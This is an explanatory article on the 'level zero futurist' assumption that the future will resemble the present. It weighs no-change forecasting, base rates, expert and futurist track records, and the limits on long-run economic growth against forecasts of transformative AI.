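# The "level zero futurist" view that the future will resemble the present, and the objections to it

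## What a level zero futurist assumes

A level zero futurist expects the future to be like the present in every respect that matters for planning. Such a person accepts that prices will rise, governments will fall and phones will get thinner, but leaves out any technology that changes how people live or who makes the decisions. Their description of 2050 will probably include people who commute to jobs, pay off mortgages and vote for human politicians, much as in 2026. The phrase is an informal label that critics of this view use more than its holders do. The view itself is common and often sensible. It matters especially in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because it rules out any forecast of world-changing AI before anyone has looked at the evidence.

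The level zero view has two main rivals. According to one, existing trends will lead to a very different world if they merely continue. According to the other, which some of its defenders call "AI as normal technology", AI will change society a good deal but slowly, as electricity and other earlier technologies did. People on all sides appeal to the past, so "things will go on as they are" doesn't identify a particular view until one specifies which things will go on and in what sense.

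### Same level, same rate, same society

A no-change forecast puts a quantity at its latest value, or at its recent average. If $y_T$ is the value today, the forecast for $h$ years ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

however large $h$ is. Forecasters also call this a persistence forecast or a zeroth-order forecast. Lecture notes from Duke University, *Simple forecasting models*, justify it with the random walk, a series that takes a random step each period. If the steps average zero, the past holds no information about which way the series will move next, and its present position is the best guess. If the steps average some other number $\alpha$, the best guess becomes $y_T + h\alpha$. That is a trend forecast, or first-order forecast: the quantity keeps changing at its recent rate. For things that grow by a percentage, forecasters usually fit the trend to the logarithm, which amounts to assuming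 that the percentage stays fixed.

If an economy has been growing 2% a year, a forecaster who assumes its size won't change expects it to be as large in 2050 as in 2026. One who assumes the trend will continue expects it to be about 1.6 times as large, since $1.02^{24} \approx 1.61$. Both could sincerely say that they expect more of the same. But output can stay at its 2026 level only if growth stops in 2026, so the first forecaster is also predicting a sudden change in the growth rate.

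In ordinary talk, "business as usual" tends to mean that change continues at a steady rate. Jim Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, sorted the images of the future he had met in different cultures into four kinds. He called one of them "continuation" and, in a 1998 essay quoted by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), described it as usually "continued economic growth". Someone who holds that image expects the world to become richer than it is now.

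On a looser reading, the kind of society persists, even if the size of the economy and its growth rate change. People still work for wages, firms still compete, and humans still run the governments and the armies. This is the charitable way to understand a level zero futurist. A prediction that the economy will stay the same size would be wrong nearly every year, but an economy 1.6 times as large can still consist of employers, employees and parliaments. Over longer periods, it is harder for both the growth rate and the kind of society to stay the same. Growth of 2% a year multiplies output about sevenfold in a century and more than fiftyfold in two, and it would be surprising if nothing else changed.

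The readings also conflict over shorter periods, because a forecaster can't hold everything constant at once. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt wrote for his forecasting course, gives the example of Tesla, whose revenue grew around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. If that growth continued, Tesla would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. So either Tesla's growth slows or the US economy becomes quite unfamiliar. Steinhardt guesses that it's better to hold the economy steady in this case, but he offers no general rule for such conflicts and leaves his students to choose one as an exercise. Much of the disagreement about AI is about what to hold constant.

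The accuracy of a no-change forecast also depends on how far ahead it extends. Steinhardt asks his students how many people the United States deported in 2018 and gives them the yearly figures up to 2016. The 2016 figure is 332,227 and the answer is 337,287, so a student who repeats the latest number is off by 1.5%. (The average of the last five years, about 382,000, is less accurate.) Steinhardt rightly presents this as a success for the method. But in the same table the figure rises from 165,168 in 2002 to 379,739 in 2009, so a forecaster who repeated the 2002 number would have been roughly right for a year or two, but would have had less than half the true total by 2009. To judge whether a statistic will stay stable, Steinhardt would look at how much it has varied in the past and how much direct power the current government has over it, though neither check is easy to apply to "society".

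### Reference classes and base rates

Often there is no series of past values to extend, so the forecaster looks at similar past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book on unusually accurate forecasters. Someone tells you a great deal about the Renzetti family and asks whether they own a pet. A good forecaster first finds the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and then adjusts that number up or down based on the details about the family.

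Assuming no change also protects people from their own optimism. A student who adds up the time needed for each problem on a homework sheet may estimate seven hours, although the last three sheets each took between twelve and sixteen. Averaging the times for those earlier sheets gives a no-change forecast. The level zero futurist's case is strongest here, because base rates are meant to correct for detailed stories about why this time will be different.

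The problem is that the forecaster has to choose a reference class. In his lecture notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), Steinhardt estimates the chance that Joe Biden, then 288 days into his term, would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding presidents who had left office by day 288 raises this to 49 out of 53, or 92%. Death rates for a man of 78 give about 85%. These estimates are close enough that the choice of class hardly matters here.

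In another of Steinhardt's examples, the forecast depends entirely on the choice of reference class. Before the 2016 election, one article gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning because it classed him with candidates who are good with the media but could never be president. No one in that class had ever won, because its definition ruled that out. Classing AI with "overhyped technologies" or "technologies that remade the world" also assumes the answer. Steinhardt advises using the simplest class available or averaging over many. That helps, but even the simple classes for AI (new software products, general-purpose technologies, new kinds of intelligent agent) lead to very different forecasts.

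A base rate of zero out of $n$ doesn't justify a probability of zero. One rough rule, a special case of a formula due to Laplace, gives an event that hasn't happened in any of its $n$ chances a probability of $1/(n+2)$ on the next one. If a colleague came late to both of your first two meetings, the rule gives a 25% chance that they will arrive on time for the third. An event that hasn't happened in twenty-two decades gets about 4% for the coming decade, and one that hasn't happened in seven gets 11%, so the estimate depends heavily on where the count begins. The rule is crude. Steinhardt points out that it would have given even odds of the first US president resigning, which is plainly too high. But it lets a forecaster treat a large change as unlikely without ruling it out.

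### Structural breaks

All of these methods assume that the past will remain a guide to the future. That assumption can fail after a structural break, a point after which the pattern in earlier data no longer holds. *Modelling our Changing World* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) describes breaks in which the average of a series jumps to a new level, its swings become wider, or the relation between two quantities, such as inflation and unemployment, changes. Its examples of causes include the First World War, the crash of 1929, the oil crises of the 1970s and the discovery of penicillin.

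Castle and Hendry contrast non-stationary series with stationary ones, whose average and variability stay the same over time. Any stretch of a stationary series looks much like any other, which is roughly how a level zero futurist treats the present. Castle and Hendry think that almost all social, political and economic systems are non-stationary, because of both gradual evolution and abrupt shifts. Ruling out abrupt shifts is therefore not enough to get the level zero view. Someone who expects none should still extend the trends, and those may lead to a very different future. To expect a future like the present, they must also assume that the trends are weak, will level off, or concern things that don't much affect how people live.

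Breaks also cause trend forecasts to fail. Castle and Hendry divide British carbon dioxide emissions since 1860 into four periods. Emissions were higher in each successive period until the fourth, from 1980 to 2016, when they fell below the level of the third. Anyone who had extended the trend of the first 120 years would have predicted a rise instead of a fall. Repeating the latest value each year works fairly well after a sudden jump, because the forecast is badly wrong once and then starts from the new level. But this only helps people who can forecast again the next year. Someone who takes out a thirty-year loan or chooses a career based on a single forecast gets no such correction.

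### How large a change counts

Most of these arguments concern one possible break with the present, transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the size of the effect, so the system need not think like a human.

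Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met the definition of transformative AI took it to mean a smaller change than intended, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison to the industrial revolution sound routine. To correct this, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

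Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) make finer distinctions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has, and they grade such changes by breadth and extremity. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. "Transformative AI" would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would probably lead to a general rise in productivity. "Radically transformative AI" would also shift the basic measures of human progress, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This last category corresponds to what Karnofsky calls "transformative AI", and the definition above uses the term in his more demanding sense.

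A level zero futurist expects AI to matter less than electricity did. Someone who doubts that AI will rival the industrial revolution but expects it to matter about as much as electricity is not a level zero futurist, because they expect daily life and most occupations to change. Their position is much closer to the view of AI as a normal technology. Nuclear weapons are hard to classify under the level zero view, because they changed which countries could destroy each other but left daily routines alone. Whether the result counts as "the same kind of society" depends on the purpose of the forecast, such as planning a household or a defence policy.

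### A belief, a rule and a feeling

Even once the size of the change is settled, "I don't expect anything like that" can mean different things. It may express a belief that large change is improbable, which can be tested against evidence and given a probability. It may instead describe a working rule to plan as if nothing large will happen. Someone can put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 30% and still pay into a pension as usual, because the pension is worth having if the change doesn't come and they have no idea what to do differently if it does. Whether such a rule is a good one depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so a rule that suits a saver may suit a government badly. Or the statement may express a feeling that talk of large change is unsettling or a bit silly.

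People confuse these without noticing. They start to treat a sound rule for their own savings as a finding about the world, and they judge an idea improbable just because it sounds like science fiction. The feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction should be discussed separately, partly because it has its own scale.

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI later known for his warnings about it, published a ranking of "future shock levels" from SL0 to SL4. "Future shock" is an older phrase for the distress people feel at too much change too quickly. Each level is a set of ideas and, roughly, the people comfortable with them.

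| Level | Ideas a person at this level can face calmly | Typical people, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | The frontier of current technology, such as virtual reality, and living to a hundred | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
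| SL3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human, copying a mind into a computer | Transhumanists, who want technology to extend human abilities |
| SL4 | Intelligence far beyond the human and the end of life as we know it | A small group who expected exactly that |

The resemblance between SL0 and "level zero" is misleading. When the Foresight Institute introduced the scale to its readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, it told them to look for the level they could meet with "calm acceptance". They had probably found it if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky. The institute said it endorsed no level as correct. In a message to a mailing list the next year, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he had meant the scale to show which ideas a person could "take in stride", and that merely knowing about an idea didn't count. He joked that New Age believers belonged at about SL −3,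 since pyramids could still impress them. He also conceded that nearly everyone was already using the levels to describe which ideas fascinated a person, and that he should probably revise the document to match.

Peter de Blanc's post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* treats the levels as beliefs about which technologies will arrive, and several commenters objected that this was no longer the original idea. One, who no longer expected a superhuman intelligence, said he was still comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild. Another compared a person's shock level to a fear of heights. Standing near cliffs for a month will reduce the fear without teaching the person anything new about cliffs.

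A person can be at SL4 and still hold the level zero view, having thought about superhuman machines for years and concluded that they aren't coming. The opposite case, in which someone finds the subject disturbing and therefore fears that some of it is true, is at least as common.

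## The case for expecting no change

The level zero view gets most of its support from the poor record of people who forecast large changes. Economists with detailed models and experienced political experts have often done no better than a rule that repeats the latest figure. Futurists, who make bolder predictions about the more distant future, have usually been wrong more often than right. A level zero futurist can therefore present the view as modest, since anyone who expects the world of 2050 to be unrecognisable claims foresight that earlier forecasters also claimed and mostly lacked.

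### A benchmark that anyone can compute

A forecaster can be right most of the time without any special knowledge. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, someone who predicts a dry day every morning is right 95% of the time. Measuring what a forecaster adds therefore requires a comparison with how well a person with no special knowledge would have done on the same questions. The no-change forecast is the usual standard because anyone can compute it from the latest figure without a theory.

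Forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the no-change forecast}}$$

Suppose unemployment is 5% today and turns out to be 6% in a year. The no-change forecast misses by one point. An economist who predicted 5.8% misses by 0.2 points and scores 0.8, while one who predicted 3.5% misses by 2.5 points and scores −1.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score of zero means that the forecaster might as well have repeated the latest figure. A negative score means that anyone who relied on the forecast would have been closer to the truth by assuming no change. (In practice the errors in the formula are averages over many forecasts, because a single success or failure is mostly luck.)

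The no-change forecast always scores exactly zero, so people who predict a change have to show that they can beat it. Beating it is harder than it sounds, partly because people leave things out when they reason in detail. Steinhardt's homework example is a case of the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives another example, in which a student with a class at 9:10 works out that the ride takes six minutes on a fast bike, leaves at 9:04 and arrives at 9:20, just like the last three times. The estimate left out the time spent finding the keys and locking the bike, which the earlier arrival times already included.

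Official statistics can be just as stable, as with the deportation figures for 2016 and 2018. The share of US government spending that went to social protection in 2015 was also close to its average over the previous five years. But Steinhardt says the method works less well for arrests at the border, which can change quickly. Deportations and border arrests are both part of immigration policy, so the subject of a statistic isn't enough to tell whether it will stay stable.

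### Exchange rates

The best-known case of a no-change forecast outperforming expert models comes from economics. After the major currencies began to float in March 1973, economists developed models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, trade and expected inflation. The models fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether the models could also forecast data that had not been used to build them.

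Meese and Rogoff fitted three leading models to monthly data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark and the yen, as well as its average rate against a group of currencies. They made forecasts for one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added a month of data, refitted the models and made new forecasts, repeating this until June 1981. Models of this kind require future interest rates and incomes to forecast an exchange rate, so they gave the models a large advantage by supplying the values that actually occurred.

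Even with this help, none of the models in the main comparison had a smaller typical error than simply repeating the current rate, at any horizon. The measure was the root mean square error: square each miss, take the average, then take the square root, so that large misses count heavily. In a further version of the test, Meese and Rogoff used price levels in place of the monetary variables. The errors from that version give these skill scores:

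| Exchange rate and horizon | Error of no-change forecast | Errors of the three models | Skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/yen, 1 month | 3.70% | 3.70% to 4.42% | 0 to −0.19 |
| Dollar/mark, 12 months | 12.98% | 15.25% to 17.52% | −0.17 to −0.35 |
| Dollar/pound, 12 months | 9.96% | 12.28% to 14.77% | −0.23 to −0.48 |
| Dollar average, 12 months | 8.65% | 9.45% to 10.48% | −0.09 to −0.21 |

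Forecasting a trend didn't do better overall than forecasting no change. When Meese and Rogoff added the average past change to the current exchange rate, the errors for the pound fell by about half a percentage point six and twelve months ahead, but the forecasts for the yen and the dollar average became much worse.

Their explanation for results like these supports the level zero view. Exchange rates probably don't follow a random walk exactly, but a model has to estimate its coefficients from a few years of noisy data, and errors in those estimates can make its forecasts worse than those from a simple assumption that is roughly right. A no-change forecast avoids these errors because it has no coefficients to estimate. Similarly, a correct theory of how society changes may predict less accurately than an assumption of no change if the theory's quantities are badly measured.

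The result has exceptions. One variant of a model beat the no-change forecast by about two percentage points in forecasting the dollar average twelve months ahead. *Was It Real?* (1985), a follow-up by the same economists, found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years. Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, argue that the no-change forecast is unbeatable only on measures that depend solely on the size of the errors. A trader may care more about which way a currency will move than by how much, and a no-change forecast gives no direction.

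The winning forecasts were themselves bad, which is a bigger problem for the level zero view. Meese and Rogoff wrote that the random walk "does not predict well", and its typical error for the yen was over 18% at one year. Exchange rates did change, often by a lot, but the models couldn't forecast the movement. Today's rate was the best single guess, but anyone who expected next year's rate to match it would have been badly surprised. Currencies are also an unusual case, because traders who foresee a rise buy at once, so the rise happens immediately instead of later. There is no comparable reason for technological progress to be impossible to foresee.

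### Political forecasts

Politics has no such traders, and experts there did little better. Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people whose work involved judging political and economic events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose, maintain or gain strength at the next election. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

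The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the experts also did slightly worse, on average, than simple algorithms that always predicted "more of the same". Years of experience made no clear difference. Experts who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea. The foxes sometimes beat the simple algorithms, though not by much.

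More elaborate statistical models outperformed all the human forecasters. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes a passage from Tetlock's book reporting that the best human forecasters could hardly predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best class of models explained 47% on average. Those models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Their success shows that the past holds much more information than a no-change forecast uses, which counts against the view that "more of the same" is the most people can know about the future.

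In Tetlock's comparison, "more of the same" can also mean a steady rate. If growth has been 2.5% a year, the no-change answer to the question about growth is the middle range, 1.75% to 3.25%, so people who expect current trends to continue can cite the comparison too.

The direction of the experts' mistakes is better evidence for the level zero view. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Experts did this more than educated amateurs, and hedgehogs more than foxes. Tetlock also found that imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely, especially if it involves change. After such exercises, people sometimes gave alternative outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. A person who has read many vivid stories about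 the future might therefore do well to consider each of them less likely than it seems.

Researchers dispute how far these findings generalise. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had been harder on the experts than they deserved. The questions were difficult, and the experts had to choose among fixed answers. Tetlock and colleagues themselves say the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best work, since the experts were anonymous and had nothing to win.

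A later competition gave forecasters better reasons to try. From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had five teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions about matters such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. The best method of Tetlock's team, which combined many people's forecasts, gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The top 2% of the team's forecasters did just as well the following year, so their success wasn't just luck. Some people in the competition reacted too much to news, but reacting too little was the more serious mistake. Someone with a strong prior belief in the status quo is most prone to that mistake, though it isn't quite the same as expecting no change.

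Questions in such competitions often ask whether something new will happen by a certain date, and the answer is usually no. Michal Dubrawski relays a rough count from Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the public forecasting site Metaculus, that about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had ended in "yes". "No" doesn't always mean that nothing changed (a question may ask whether a president will still be in office), but the count gives a rough idea of how often things stay the same.

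It doesn't follow that one should always say no. IARPA scored forecasters by the square of the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a lower score is better. If 30% of questions end in "yes", the following strategies give these average scores:

- certain of "no" every time: 0.30
- 50% every time: 0.25
- 30% every time: 0.21

Someone who is certain that nothing will happen scores worse than someone who gives every question a 50% chance, despite being right 70% of the time. The share of questions that end in "yes" can also change. By Aguirre's count, it was 54% between 1 March and early July 2020, as the pandemic spread. A forecaster who still said 30% would have scored about 0.31 over those months, worse than one who said 50%.

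### Predicted changes that did not arrive

Tetlock's questions mostly concerned the next few years. Predictions about technology cover longer periods, and many of the famous failures are about machines taking over human work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. Some thinkers expected factory automation to produce a "leisure society". *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, lists this among the failed prophecies that helped to discredit the study of the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by about 2010 and then expected them to be everywhere by 2019. Someone who doubted all of these forecasts would have been right.

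Pessimists have done no better. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". People also expected computers around the world to fail when the year 2000 began, but almost nothing happened. This second example supports the level zero view less than it seems to, because programmers had spent years fixing the fault, and a prediction can fail because people believed it and acted on it.

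Futurists' overall record depends on how their predictions are scored, and two people who scored it reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Futurist predictions*, a long review by the software engineer Dan Luu, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those with enough clear predictions to judge, Kurzweil was right 7% of the time (4 out of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames the futurists' weak knowledge of their subjects, their habit of applying one big idea to everything and their failure to study past mistakes. Many also assumed that exponential growth would continue. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He assumed that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, but the actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in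 the United States.

Holden Karnofsky judges futurists much less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked a research group, Arb, to score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. He chose these three science fiction writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov was right on 44% of his predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the predictions that Arb rated difficult than on the rest, while Heinlein got one of his seventeen difficult predictions right. Karnofsky calls the group mediocre but not hopeless, considering how little effort they seem to have put in.

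Luu objects that this scoring "rounds up", and argues that a near miss is still a miss. Counting all ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong would lower the three rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. Arb also marked as right some predictions that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. Luu also disputes Karnofsky's reading of a study in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false and still calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true".

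Luu is right about the vague predictions, and his stricter scoring is better for deciding whether to rely on a particular forecaster. But under strict scoring, a forecast can count as wrong because of its date or mechanism even when the predicted change happens, and those errors matter less to someone who wants to know whether the future will be like the present. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, illustrates the difference. Reviewers judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) took Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% sure of their forecasts and so concluded that they had been grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but points out that getting almost half of a list of interesting predictions right still takes some foresight.

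Neither of them compares the futurists with a no-change forecast, which is the comparison the level zero view needs. Someone who denied everything on Asimov's list would have been right 56% of the time and narrowly beaten him, but would have missed the smartphone, because Asimov wrote that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books. That 56% would be the no-change forecast's score only if every item on the list had been a prediction of change, and some were not. Asimov also wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, which a level zero futurist could have said too.

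Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme predictions. He narrowly won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, as Britain left on 31 January 2020. Luu admires the record but notes that this cautious method can never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. The method helps identify foolish claims, but it gives little idea of what 2050 will be like.

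In *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* (2021), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to describe 2050 while staying cautious. He advises forecasters to be incrementalists, because human nature hardly changes and "the future will look a lot like the past." He thinks Cicero, brought to the present day, would soon recognise its quarrels about inequality and democracy. In his view, someone forecasting 2021 from 1992 should have ignored imaginary inventions and looked at what already existed in an early form, such as mobile phones, the internet and rising college costs. Ideas from the 1960s and 1970s took half a century to spread from academic books to Super Bowl advertisements.

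Yet Hoel's list for 2050 includes a city on Mars, mostly online education, women earning well over 70% of degrees, and AI that writes much of what people read and takes work from lawyers and programmers. He makes these predictions by extending trends that he could already see. His method rules out magnetic cars and uploaded minds, but the 2050 it predicts doesn't resemble 2021, so only his introduction supports the level zero view.

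### One year and thirty years

Most of the evidence for no-change forecasts covers short periods. Meese and Rogoff tested forecasts up to twelve months ahead. In Tetlock's study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. The level zero view is about decades, and a rule that predicts very well over one year can predict poorly over thirty.

Suppose that a structural break has a 3% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of earlier years. A forecast of "no change" then has a 97% chance of being right over one year. Over thirty years, the chance that no break happens falls to $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. The forecast is more likely to be wrong than right if it covers twenty-three years or more.

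| Chance of a break each year | No break in 1 year | No break in 10 years | No break in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 3% | 97% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% |

If the chance of a break is 3% a year, someone who forecasts no change every year has a better than even chance of being right twenty years in a row. That record would be evidence that breaks are uncommon, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a 3% yearly chance from a 1% chance, and the difference between those is large over thirty years.

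A defender of the level zero view can answer that the 3% is invented, because nobody knows the yearly chance of a break. Those who claim to know it have usually set it too high. Tetlock's experts overestimated change, and the futurists on Luu's list overestimated it even more. The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of experts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a broadcaster can choose between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue, and that experts who want attention should be strident. Even when a break comes, the people who predict breaks tend to miss it. Gardner and Tetlock knew of no one who had forecast any of the three biggest events of early 2011: the Arab uprisings, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and the killing of Osama bin Laden.

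This is a good reason to distrust any particular story about the future, but a weaker reason to expect no break at all. All three events of 2011 happened, and failing to predict them did not make them less likely. People also make the opposite error of expecting too little change. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* finds that educated opinion has almost always badly underestimated what would become technically possible, while futurists were far more accurate about that but often too early with their dates. The essay is based on its author's reading of old technology predictions, not on a systematic survey. If its finding is right, the failures of Simon and Kurzweil are better evidence about when such changes happen than about whether they do.

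Even a generous correction for exaggeration leaves a substantial risk. If forecasters who say 3% a year are overstating the chance threefold, the true figure is 1%, which still gives a 26% chance of a break within thirty years. Uncertainty about the yearly chance also leaves a substantial risk. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 5% equally plausible should put the chance of thirty unbroken years at about 59%, the average of the two results in the table. To be 90% sure of no break in thirty years, a person must believe the yearly chance is below roughly 0.35%, or one in 285. The bad record of past futurists can justify lowering an estimate, but it isn't enough to show that the yearly chance is that small.

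## The case that continuing trends lead to a different world

An epidemic that doubles every few days, or an economy that doubles every few decades, can make the world unrecognisable just by continuing to grow at the same rate. People who expect the future to resemble the present should therefore be able to say which trends will stop, and why.

### Cases, beds and daily life

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, by Steinhardt, lists three no-change forecasts that someone thinking about the coronavirus in mid-February 2020 could have made for the end of March: the world in general would look the same, the number of available intensive-care beds would stay the same, or the number of cases would stay the same. Steinhardt thinks most people would have rejected the forecast about cases if asked. Yet they kept assuming that the world would look the same, which was likely only if cases stopped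 rising.

A forecaster would have done better to extend the trend in case numbers and then work out what that many cases would do to hospitals and daily life. Extending the trend in available beds would have been useless, because the beds weren't filling yet. In this example, infections drove the other changes by filling beds and leading governments to close schools, while empty beds in February did nothing to slow infections. So a forecaster should start with the quantity that drives the others, even while it is still tiny.

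The choice of scale also mattered. In late February, confirmed cases in the United Kingdom were rising by around 0.002 per million people each day. Extended in a straight line, that adds about one case a week in a country of 67 million, too few for anyone to plan for. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted much better from the end of February to the middle of March, and it predicted far more cases. But at one doubling every 4.5 days, a few hundred cases would become eight billion in about 25 doublings, or less than four months, and the virus took much longer than that to spread. The exponential forecast was badly wrong about the summer, but in February it was a better guide than the assumption that life would go on as usual.

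Economists face the same choice of scale. Growth theory usually assumes that productivity rises by a constant percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount instead. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% a year by the time it reaches 200. Over a decade, this hardly differs from steady 2% growth. After a thousand years, productivity would be 21 times its starting level if it rose by two points a year, and about 400 million times if it rose by 2% a year.

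### Two per cent a year for eight thousand years

Karnofsky uses this kind of arithmetic against the idea that steady growth is normal. He gives the name "Business As Usual" to a world whose economy always grows a few per cent a year, so that life changes noticeably but people can keep up. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky asks how long such a world could last. An economy that grows 2% a year is $1.02^n$ times as large after $n$ years, so it reaches $10^{70}$ times its present size when

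$$n = \frac{70}{\log_{10} 1.02} \approx \frac{70}{0.0086} \approx 8{,}140 \text{ years}$$

Karnofsky uses 8,200 years, which gives a growth factor of about $3 \times 10^{70}$, and compares this with the number of atoms in the Milky Way. He divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion suns, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, to get about $5.4 \times 10^{69}$ atoms. No one could bring in more atoms from outside by then, because even light would need far longer than 8,200 years to leave the galaxy. Each atom would therefore have to support five or six economies the size of today's.

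The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His version, quoted in Vinding's *The future of growth* (2020), assumes that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy in about 3,500 years, and by a factor of $10^{200}$ in ten thousand. Growth in energy use would reach physical limits sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use grew 2% a year, the heat would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years, and energy use would equal the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500. However, an economy can grow somewhat faster than its energy use.

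Some readers objected that economic value doesn't have to use matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky asks us to suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person living a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still.

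Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove impossibility. He also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value, and leaves the defence of that assumption for another time. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Statisticians measure growth by comparing each year's goods with those of nearby years, and a chain of thousands of such comparisons may be a poor measure of how much better off people are at the end than at the beginning. Official growth figures could perhaps stay at 2% for longer than people's lives could keep improving at that rate. Still, the thought experiment makes it very hard to believe in ten thousand years of steady growth in anything people would recognise as wealth.

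Karnofsky describes three main ways for steady growth to end:

- **Stagnation:** growth fades until the economy stops getting larger.
- **Explosion:** growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.
- **Collapse:** a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, does so much damage that growth never returns to its present level.

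Vinding expects growth rates to end up near zero. Karnofsky doesn't think a gradual slowdown is the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over the long run.

### How much a distant limit shows about this century

At 2% annual growth, the economy of 2100 would be 4.3 times as large as that of 2026, and there are more than enough atoms to support an economy of that size. The calculation shows only that growth must slow at some point in the next 8,200 years. If the slowdown were equally likely to start in any of those years, the chance of it starting before 2100 would be about 0.9%.

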